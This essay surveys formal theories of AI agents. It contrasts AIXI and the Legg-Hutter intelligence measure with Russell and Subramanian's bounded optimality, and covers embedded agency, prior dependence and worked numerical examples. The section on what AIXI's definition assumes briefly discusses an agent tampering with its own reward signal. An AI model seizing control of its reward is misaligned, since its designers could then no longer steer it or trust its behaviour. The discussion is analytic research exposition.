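# Designing an agent for the real world versus defining an ideal agent for all possible worlds

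## Two questions about agents, and the ideas needed to ask them

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word *agent* for anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, delivery robots and people are all agents in this sense. A formal theory of agents tries to state mathematically what it means for an agent to act as well as possible, and it can start from either of two quite different questions. The first is how an ideal agent would act, whatever world it turned out to be in. The second is which program a designer should run in this world, which contains the designer, the computer and everything that might happen to the computer.

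These two questions can have different answers, even though they can look like the general and particular forms of a single question. An everyday example is enough to show this.

Suppose a company wants a robot to fetch parcels in the only warehouse it owns, and has two programs to choose from. The first stores the best route between every pair of shelves in that building. It fetches 100 parcels an hour from the first morning, but in any other building it drives into walls. The second has no floor plan. It spends a week exploring whatever building it is in, then fetches 90 parcels an hour. The first program is better for the company, even though the second does far better over a thousand assorted buildings, because the stored routes work in only one of them.

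The learner can also be the better answer to the designer's question. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the landlord will rearrange the shelves the day after delivery. The route table would then average 80 parcels an hour (100 with probability 0.8, nothing otherwise), while the learner would still manage 90 after its first week. Unless the company needs the parcels very soon, it should pick the learner, even though it has no interest in any other building. The choice depends on what the company expects to happen in this one warehouse.

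*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple learning program. The program keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation, and nine times out of ten it takes the action that looks best. The paper's measure averages an agent's success over all computable worlds, giving simple worlds more weight. The simple learner ranks above Deep Blue on this measure because Deep Blue can only play chess. That seems right as a ranking of generality, but Deep Blue was still the better choice for beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

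*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gives the main reason for considering all possible worlds, which is that designers know neither the goal nor the environment in advance, except in special cases. An agent that does well everywhere would spare them from having to know. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hutter and Legg, acknowledges the objection that average performance over every computable world may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. It adds that anyone who narrows the set of worlds is making strong extra assumptions, whether or not they write them down.

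### Agents, environments and policies

Both questions depend on the same ideas, most of which Legg and Hutter introduce with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show before the coins settle. A player who guesses right keeps both coins.

The player is the agent, and whatever produces, tosses and hands over the coins is the *environment*. Each guess is an action, the coins as they land are an observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is a reward. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the chances of each action, based on the history. Two examples are "always guess 1" and "guess 1 for twenty rounds, then guess whichever number has come up most often".

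Comparing policies requires *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so guessing 1 is worth 50 cents a round and guessing 2 is worth 25. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two times in three, 2 becomes the better guess.

A policy is an abstract mapping from every possible history to an action, and a machine can't run a mapping directly. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) therefore separate the agent function, which is such a mapping, from the agent program, the finite code that a machine runs to produce the behaviour. The difference matters because running code takes time. If the program is still calculating when the coins settle, the player has made no guess, however good the guess would have been. Russell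 and Subramanian want a theory of optimal programs because "it is over programs that designers have control". Taking this *designer's standpoint* means judging whole programs before they start, by what the designer expects to follow from running each one.

### Reward, utility and the weight of time

An agent's success is measured by either reward or a *utility function*. A reward is a number the agent receives from the environment as part of what it perceives. A utility function assigns a value to a history, and that value can depend on anything the history records, including the agent's own actions. Reward is the special case in which a history's value is the last reward in it.

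In the warehouse, the reward might be one point whenever the scanner at the loading bay beeps. A robot that waves the same parcel past the scanner all afternoon would collect thousands of points. A utility function based on what the robot had done, counting each parcel only once, would give that afternoon almost nothing. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that the best program for a given utility function may contain no representation of that function. The route table is an example, since it holds distances and turns but nothing about what deliveries are worth.

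Time complicates the measure, because which agent is better can depend on how much later rounds count. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that spends 80 rounds trying things out, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that.

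The usual method is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by some number below one for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds ahead counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred rounds ahead counts as about 0.004. At that rate the explorer does badly, with a discounted average near 0.21 against 0.9 for its rival. The factor has to rise above roughly 0.998 before the explorer does better than its rival. Genewein and colleagues note that for tasks without an end there is no single right way to weigh the near future against the far future, so whoever states the problem has to choose. Orseau and Ring write the choice as a *horizon function*, which gives each moment a weight, with the weights adding up to one.

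### Weighing possible worlds

So far the coins have had known odds. An agent that does not know which world it is in needs a list of possible worlds and a way to weigh them.

The widest list anyone has made precise is the set of *computable* processes. A process is computable if some program, given all the time and memory it needs, can reproduce it. If the process involves chance, the program only has to calculate the probabilities. No program can reproduce a typical endless run of real coin tosses, but a very short one can output the probability of heads on each toss, which is one half. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that the physical universe lies outside this set. But Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could simulate.

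There are infinitely many computable processes, so they cannot all have equal weight. The standard solution is to give simpler ones more weight. *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, makes "simple" precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny K, because a short loop prints it. A long patternless string has a K close to its own length. Most strings have a K close to their length because there are so few short programs. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

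No program can compute K for every string, so in practice people can only approximate it. K also depends on the reference machine, although changing the machine alters the K of any string by at most a constant, the length of the code one machine needs to imitate the other. Legg and Hutter expect that constant to be small for reasonable machines, but Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice may matter in practice. It could matter because, under the usual scheme, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight, so twenty extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

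Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity with a question from intelligence tests. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers equally well but gives 58 next. The reason to reject it is that it takes much more to write down than the rule that gives 10.

A *weighted mixture* is a list of hypotheses, each with a weight, whose combined prediction is the weighted average of their separate predictions. *Bayes' rule* updates the weights by multiplying each one by the probability its hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescaling them to add up to one. For example, the coin game might have only two hypotheses, that the coins are fair and that each lands heads nine times in ten. If the second takes three more bits to describe, it starts with an eighth of the first's weight, or 11% of the total, and the mixture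 favours guessing 1. If two heads then come up, the biased hypothesis rises to 29%, because it gave that result a probability of 0.81 and the fair one gave it 0.25. The fair hypothesis is still much more likely, but the best guess is now 2, with a probability of 41.1% against 40.8% for 1. After three such rounds in a row, the biased hypothesis has 81% of the weight.

The mixture's predictions almost surely converge on the true probabilities if the process that generates the agent's experience is among the hypotheses, with some weight above zero. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the customary name for this condition, the *grain of truth*. If it fails, the predictions may settle on something false. Suppose the coins land heads 70% of the time. Neither hypothesis is right, but "fair" fits the results better, so the player grows ever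 surer that the coins are fair and keeps guessing 1, which wins 42% of rounds, when guessing 2 would win 49%.

The *universal prior* is a mixture over every computable world, in which a world's weight halves for each extra bit needed to describe it. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses unlimited computation to maximise expected reward under this prior.

### Outside the game and inside the world

Everything above treats the agent and the environment as separate, with a channel between them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what this leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy is playing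 real life, so she is inside the environment she is trying to influence.

Alexei stands for the *separated* agent, which many authors call "Cartesian" or "dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Emmy stands for the *embedded* agent. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an agent like Emmy differs: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. Her size alone is a problem for the learning method just described, because an agent that cannot store one complete description of its world can hardly have the true description on its list, as the grain of truth condition requires.

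AIXI is an agent like Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes the same comparison and identifies the underlying assumption that the agent's actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. This assumption is false for a warehouse robot. A forklift can crush its onboard computer, a flat battery can stop it mid-calculation, and a technician can replace its code. A separated agent can model the forklift as a source of low rewards, but it cannot represent the possibility that the collision will stop its policy from running or replace it with a different one.

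The separated/embedded distinction tends to coincide with the distinction between the two questions, but they are not the same. Russell and Subramanian take the designer's standpoint, and their notion of *bounded optimality* (being the best program that a given machine can run for a given set of tasks) respects the limits of the hardware, but the environment in their model still cannot alter the program. Meulemans and colleagues keep the aim of an ideal agent for all computable worlds and make it embedded by having it predict its own actions along with everything else. Orseau and Ring both take the designer's standpoint and make the agent embedded. Their designer picks an initial program, and from then on the world computes that program and may alter or destroy it.

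### A short chronology

The mathematics begins with Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which assigns prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the machine inputs that produce them. Russell and Subramanian set out bounded optimality in 1995. In 2000, Hutter combined Solomonoff's prediction theory with decision theory to produce AIXI, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter used the same idea to define a score for any agent. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and their 2012 paper on space-time embedding also had the environment perform the agent's computation. The subject has revived since 2025 with papers by Wyeth and Hutter and by Meulemans and colleagues. Many of the same people now work together. Hutter co-wrote both of those papers, and he, Orseau,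 Wyeth and Legg all co-wrote the 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues.

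## Ideal agents scored over all computable worlds

If a designer knew exactly how the environment behaves, the best agent would be easy to define as the one with the highest expected total reward in that environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from this definition, then drops the assumption that the environment is known. It replaces the unknown true environment with the universal prior and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The resulting agent is AIXI.

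### Building AIXI

An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept (an observation together with a reward), based on the history and the agent's latest action. AIXI's hypotheses are all such rules that a program can compute, plus some whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. Each has weight 2^−K(μ) under the universal prior. The weights sum to at most one because no complete program on the reference machine is the beginning of another.

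Adding up the weighted predictions gives the mixture, written ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

Here a₁…aₜ are the actions so far, e₁…eₜ are the percepts, and the sum runs over every environment in the class. To find the probability of a possible next percept, AIXI takes the value of ξ for the history including that percept and divides it by the value of ξ for the history without it. Environments that gave a low probability to past percepts contribute little to either value, so Bayesian updating needs no separate step.

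AIXI then plans as though ξ were the real environment. It looks ahead to a final round m, the horizon, and works backwards. For every history that could precede the last round, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then does the same for the round before, taking the best last action as settled, and so on back to the current round k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

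Each "max" is a choice the agent will make, and each Σ averages over what the environment might send back. The r's are the rewards from now until the horizon.

A case with two levers and two possible worlds illustrates the formula. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds. The right lever gives 0 in world A and 1 in world B. World B takes one more bit to describe, so A starts with a probability of two thirds and B with one third. With one round left, the right lever's expected reward is 0.33, so AIXI pulls the left one. With three rounds left, pulling left every time yields 1.5. Pulling right once reveals which world it is, and the agent can then use the better lever. That yields 3 in world B and 1 in world A, or 1.67 on average, so AIXI tries the right lever first. It does this without being programmed to be curious. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores when it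 expects the information to be worth the reward it gives up, and stops once it is sufficiently certain about the environment.

Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. An infinite horizon doesn't always work. Hutter imagines an agent that can take *l* days of holiday after working for √*l* days in a row, and earns reward only on holiday. If its last day is known, the agent works for a short stretch and then rests until the end. If there is no last day, working a little longer always gives a disproportionately longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and never earns any reward.

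### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter turn the same ingredients into a measure that applies to any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(μ, π)

Υ (capital upsilon) is the score of the agent whose policy is π. The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can never exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ, and V(μ, π) is the expected total reward for π in μ. The limit on total reward keeps every score between 0 and 1. It also makes a separate discount factor unnecessary, because each environment's rewards determine how much early and late rounds count.

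One of their toy environments is a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^−(k+4) or climb for a reward of 0. After climbing, it slides down in the next round whatever action it takes. Sliding in round k gives a reward of 2^−k, sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs and so gets a higher V in this environment and in many others like it.

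A weighted average of an agent's values in many environments equals its value in the weighted mixture of those environments. So Υ(π) is the value of π in the mixture ξ, and AIXI is the policy that maximises this value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves in general that a policy has the maximal score exactly when it is optimal for the Bayesian mixture. The paper calls this unsurprising, since the score's definition already contains the mixture. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. That evidence has to come from the argument that the formula captures what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter make this argument by formalising psychologists' definitions piece by piece.

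Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, questions one part of that argument, the preference for short programs. Solomonoff's theory treats programs as candidate answers, so preferring simple ones makes sense. In the score, the programs are more like exam questions, and since longer ones tend to be harder, arguably they should count for more. Legg and Hutter had already argued that complexity and difficulty are different things, because a very intricate world might give full reward whatever the agent does, and that the weighting is there to favour agents that prefer simple hypotheses. Hibbard concedes that with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. A finite number of environments therefore determines all but a tiny part of any agent's score.

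### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter (2006) accepted in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any specific environment, particularly before it has had time to learn.

No agent could do better than this in general. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven", with full reward forever, and action 1 leads to "hell", with none. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't choose safely, because either action leads to hell in one of them.

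Acting is also harder than predicting when no single mistake is fatal. To open a lock with a patternless 20-bit combination, any agent that starts without the combination may need about a million attempts. A predictor using the universal prior makes at most a number of mistakes proportional to K, the complexity of the computable bit sequence it is predicting, so it makes a few dozen at worst on a sequence with a 20-bit description. It makes fewer mistakes because each wrong prediction reveals the correct bit and discredits every hypothesis that shared the mistake, whereas a failed attempt at the lock rules out only one combination.

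Legg and Hutter give another example, in which twenty $10 notes lie on a table and a questioner asks "Yes or no?" for each one. Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in doing what is most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. A designer who knew about the gun, however, would not install a program that says yes every time.

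To compare the two standards, suppose agents can earn reward in only three worlds, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3, and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent P earns 1.0 in World 1 and 0.2 in each of the other two. Agent Q earns 0.4 in World 1 and 0.9 in each of the other two.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Score with K = 1, 2, 3 | Score with K = 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
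| Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5375 | 0.725 |

P's score is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575, and Q's is 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375, so P ranks higher. If the first observation revealed which world the agent was in, AIXI would behave like P in World 1 and like Q elsewhere, and would score 0.8375. If P and Q were the only policies available and nothing distinguished the worlds until it was too late to switch, AIXI would behave like P.

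The last column uses a different reference machine, on which World 3 has the shortest description and World 1 the longest. The agents and their rewards in each world are unchanged, but Q now scores far higher than the other agent.

If World 3 is the real one, P will earn 0.2 and Q will earn 0.9. A designer who knows this picks Q on either machine, without needing K. Q is also the better choice for a designer who is unsure, if World 1 is the only alternative and World 3 is more than about 46% likely.

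### What the definition takes for granted

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that share a tape for actions and a tape for percepts. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. The agent is therefore fully separated from the environment, and nothing the environment does can change how AIXI computes its next action.

The theory also ignores computation time, counting only rounds of interaction and not the time the agent spends thinking between them. Hutter uses encryption to show how much this leaves out. Given a public key and an encrypted message, AIXI has very little to *learn*, because the rule for recovering the message has a short description. Carrying out that rule by factoring the key could take more time than any real computer has. Legg and Hutter defend the omission by saying that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources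 it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. That seems fair about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't help someone choosing a program for a particular chip. Ignoring computation also has an awkward consequence inside the theory, since AIXI is not computable and so does not appear in any of the worlds it considers.

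AIXI cannot die in the ordinary sense. Some environments in its class may stop sending percepts, and Leike and Hutter (2015) mention in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this could be read as the agent's death. But the policy remains intact and would respond if another percept came. Hutter recognised in 2003 that a real robot, by contrast, may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, before it has had a chance to learn about recharging. He concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive, which a designer would have to supply.

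Reward reaches the agent as an input from a source it doesn't control. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues rewards, but they fold that system into the environment for convenience. They say the framework would be meaningless if the agent had complete control of its rewards, because the perfect agent would always give itself the maximum. Hutter thinks AIXI might tamper with its reward signal but probably wouldn't, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. That is a guess about how the environment would respond, and AIXI's definition doesn't guarantee that response.

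### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine does little harm to prediction, because it shifts the bound on the number of mistakes only by a constant. But it can multiply a world's weight in the score by an enormous factor. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the machine. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

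Hibbard showed how much the choice of machine can affect an agent's score. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and every other program starts with a long run of zeros. That environment then has a weight of one half, and the combined weight of all the others can be made as small as the builder likes, so an agent's score is almost exactly half its reward in that one environment. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue easily outranks the simple learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

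Leike and Hutter found that AIXI's behaviour is just as sensitive. The two-lever example shows why if we add a world C, in which a single pull of the right lever ends all reward for good. If the reference machine gives C 90% of the weight, and A and B share the rest two to one, then with three rounds left, trying the right lever has an expected total reward of 0.17, against 1.5 for staying with the left. The left lever remains the better choice over longer horizons, so AIXI never tries the right one. Because the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in all three worlds, nothing AIXI sees can reduce C's weight. If B is the real world, AIXI forgoes half the available reward forever.

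Their *dogmatic prior* extends this to any computable policy. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward from the first deviation onwards. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes makes the threat of zero reward less credible. If deviating could bring a reward of at most 0.01, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. This holds even for a bad policy, such as one that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly.

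An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when measured on another, a result Leike and Hutter label "Some AIXIs are stupid". There is also a machine on which doing nothing scores very close to the maximum. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they construct an *indifference prior* under which every policy is equally good, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

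Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI's Pareto optimality was used to defend it, but it does not set AIXI apart from any other policy. For any two policies that choose different actions at some point, there is a computable environment that gives one of them full reward from then on and the other none.

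Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are unnatural and hope their results will help the search for a natural one, but nobody has yet defined "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring each machine to have a short translator for the other doesn't obviously help either. When deviating from the policy could bring at most a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic one depends mainly on the policy, which may be very simple.

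Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero whatever the reference machine. But to explore enough, it takes actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The shortfall can also go to zero if the agent falls into a trap and then behaves optimally inside it. BayesExp is therefore a poor choice for a designer who has only one robot and one warehouse.

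The damage is smaller in environments where every mistake is recoverable. Leike and Hutter note that in one important class of these, the Bayesian agent converges to optimal behaviour if it looks far enough ahead. For the class of all computable environments, they conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, although it may still serve as a gold standard. This is a substantial concession, since Hutter helped to create both AIXI and the score.

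### When every agent gets the same score

Hibbard also tried replacing the infinite class of programs with finite-state environments, which have a fixed number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard gave equal weight to all such environments of a given size that never return to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, an agent that learns well and one that acts at random both score 0.5.

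The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state with one that gives 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. The agent visits the state at most once, so it cannot use its history to work out which of the two it is in, and its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. This is a version of David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every finite problem.

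Hibbard argues that our universe satisfies the condition about states, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere. The equal weights cause the problem, because they describe a collection of worlds in which the past doesn't help predict the future. A preference for short descriptions usually breaks the tie, since a world that follows a rule takes fewer bits to describe than one that follows it with a single exception. The no-free-lunch result is therefore an argument for weighting worlds unequally, which is how Hibbard uses it.

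But it doesn't show that 2^−K is the right weighting, and Hibbard's other construction shows that 2^−K can take almost any value until someone chooses the machine. Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting upper and lower limits on their length. Short programs of this kind tend to respond smoothly to what the agent does, much as physical things do. This gives up some generality to favour worlds that resemble ours. It is a modest step towards the designer's standpoint, because the weights now reflect a judgement about the world where people will use the agents.

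### Universal agents without a model of the world

AIXI predicts what the environment will do and plans accordingly. Most practical reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, skips this prediction and learns directly how much reward each action tends to bring. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that a model-free agent of this kind, which they call AIQI, can also be close to optimal in very general environments.

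In each round, AIQI predicts the return from each available action, which is the total discounted reward it would receive over the next H rounds after taking that action. The prediction comes from a Bayesian mixture, as in AIXI, but the hypotheses are rules for predicting returns rather than descriptions of worlds. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. A return only becomes known H rounds later, so each of AIQI's predictors learns from returns spaced at least H rounds apart.

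Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε > 0, some setting of AIQI's parameters brings its expected future reward within ε of the best achievable, in the long run and with probability one. AIXI has no such guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent can achieve this in all computable environments for margins below a quarter. Their result does not apply to AIQI because AIQI never entirely stops acting at random.

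The guarantee is consistent with the heaven-and-hell example because it compares AIQI with the best that is still possible after what has already happened, so an agent already in hell meets it trivially. The proof also needs a strong grain-of-truth assumption: the hypotheses must include the true distribution of AIQI's returns, which depends on AIQI's own behavior. AIQI may also perform badly if it takes over a history that another policy produced, whereas AIXI has better guarantees in that case. The result shows that an ideal agent doesn't need an explicit world model, but AIQI is still a separated agent, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much it may lose while it learns.

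### AIXItl, the version that could run

No program can compute AIXI, because no program can compute K or the exact mixture. Programs can approximate the mixture from below, but they can't compute how close the approximation is. Even if the mixture were known, planning would require averaging over every possible future up to the horizon. Hutter therefore defines a computable substitute, AIXItl, which limits computing time per round to *t* and program length to *l*.

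AIXItl chooses actions by running a set of programs. In each round, every program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule alone would favor programs that overestimate, so AIXItl uses only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under ξ. Before the first round, it tests whether each string up to a certain length is such a proof, and it keeps the programs proven this way that have no more than *l* bits. It then runs all of them in every round, for up to *t* steps each. If a program hasn't finished by then, its estimate counts as zero.

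Hutter proves that AIXItl's claims are always at least as high as those of any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. Because the comparison is between claims that programs can justify, a program that acts very well but can prove little about its prospects gets no credit for its performance. The program with the highest claim can also change from round to round, so one program may have to continue a plan that another began, which Hutter compares to taking over a stranger's chess game halfway through.

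AIXItl takes about 2^*l* · *t* steps per round, plus a still larger number at the start to check the proofs. With programs of only 125 bytes, 2^*l* is about 10^301. In the original 2000 report, Hutter wrote that the best result imaginable would be an agent that runs within time *t* and is at least as intelligent as every other program that does, but he doubted that one existed. AIXItl falls short of this because it takes 2^*l* times as long as the programs it outperforms, so a computer limited to *t* steps per round can run any one of those programs but not AIXItl.

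## The best program for a given machine

A designer can avoid the slowness of AIXItl by comparing the competing programs beforehand and installing only the best one. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so if each gets a single number for its expected success, one program or a small group of equivalent ones must score highest. That program is *bounded-optimal* for the machine and the designer's intended environments.

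### The definition

Russell and Subramanian start with a machine M that runs a program in time steps. In each step, M takes the program's internal state and the latest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by the end of the step, M does nothing or repeats its previous action while the environment keeps changing. A program's behavior in an environment therefore includes everything that happens while it is still computing.

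The designer supplies a set of possible environments E, each with a probability p(E), and a utility function U that assigns a value to the resulting course of events. The value of a program l is then

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(what happens when M runs l in E)

and the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among all the programs M can run:

l* = arg max(l) V(l, M)

Like the Legg–Hutter score, V is a weighted average of success over environments. But here the designer chooses the weights, and a program that computes for too long loses value because its actions come late. Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour *feasible* on M if some program makes M produce each action at the right moment. Feasibility is a much stricter requirement than computability, which sets no time limit.

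### Perfect actions that come too late

An agent with perfect rationality takes the best action at every instant, given what it has perceived. Such an agent is easy to define for tournament chess against grandmasters, but Russell and Subramanian argue that no program on a personal computer can play that way. A programmer could write one that searches the game to its end before making the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. They say such a program has *calculative rationality*, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate.

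A bounded-optimal chess player, by contrast, must exist. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions, although nobody knows which.

Current AI models still produce good actions too late. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game, including Snake and Tetris, and scored their progress from 0 to 100. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, a fast decision model that took about half a second, in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone wasn't enough, since another model slightly faster than Jev averaged only 4.01.

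An agent that decides how long to think must spend computation on that decision too. An agent with full *metalevel rationality* would find the best combination of computation and action for every decision, but Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the computation is often a harder problem than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer compares whole programs before any of them runs. A program may still reason about its own reasoning, but the time this takes counts against it like any other delay.

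Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to choose how long a game-playing program should plan before each move. One pass through this network takes far less computation than planning, so the choice adds almost no delay. In real-time Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a fast reflex policy controls the game while the planner works. In these games and in speed versions of the board games Hex and Go, choosing the planning time for each situation worked better than any fixed planning time.

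### An example with an uncertain deadline

Suppose a program has to act by a deadline that falls after one, two or three steps, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The program isn't told which it will be, and scores nothing if it has no answer ready. The designer has three programs to choose from. A quick one finds an answer worth 6 in one step, and a thorough one finds an answer worth 10 in three. The third is interruptible, and its answer is worth 5 after one step, 7 after two and 8 after three.

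On the original machine, the quick program always finishes in time and earns 6. The thorough one finishes only if the deadline falls after three steps, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The interruptible one is the best of the three, with an expected value of 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8. The table also gives the expected values on faster machines, with the deadlines unchanged.

| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
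|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Thorough | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Interruptible | 6.8 | 7.7 | 8 |

The thorough program is the worst choice on the original machine, even though it is the only one that ever finds the best answer. On a machine three times as fast, it always finishes before the earliest deadline and becomes the best choice. The task and the probabilities are the same in every column, so a designer who upgrades the hardware may also need to replace the program.

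The same numbers show that metalevel reasoning can take more time than it is worth. An agent that knew the deadline without spending any time to find it out could pick the best program each time and average 7.9. If finding out took one step, the agent would have no time left when the deadline fell after one step, but could still earn 6 when it fell after two and 7 when it fell after three. Its average would be 4.6, below the 6.8 it would get by running the interruptible program without checking the deadline.

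### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's worked example is a simulated mail sorter. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Each program is a sequence of ready-made decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. At the deadline, the machine acts on the answer from the best procedure it has completed.

If the deadline is known, the optimal program is provably a single procedure, the best one that finishes in time. A single procedure is also optimal if there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount. With a random deadline, a sequence of procedures can do better than a single one, because a fast procedure provides an answer to fall back on while a slower one runs. There is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality.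 Even counting only sequences in that order, 40 procedures give 2^40 of them, about a trillion, but an algorithm that builds the best sequence step by step avoids checking them all.

The simulation used 40 imaginary neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and slower networks were assumed to read more accurately. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best overall when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. At that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. The 7% depends on the assumed relation between speed and accuracy, so a real sorting office might gain more or less. But the simulation shows that a designer can compute an optimal program when the programs are simple enough.

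### Optimal up to a faster machine

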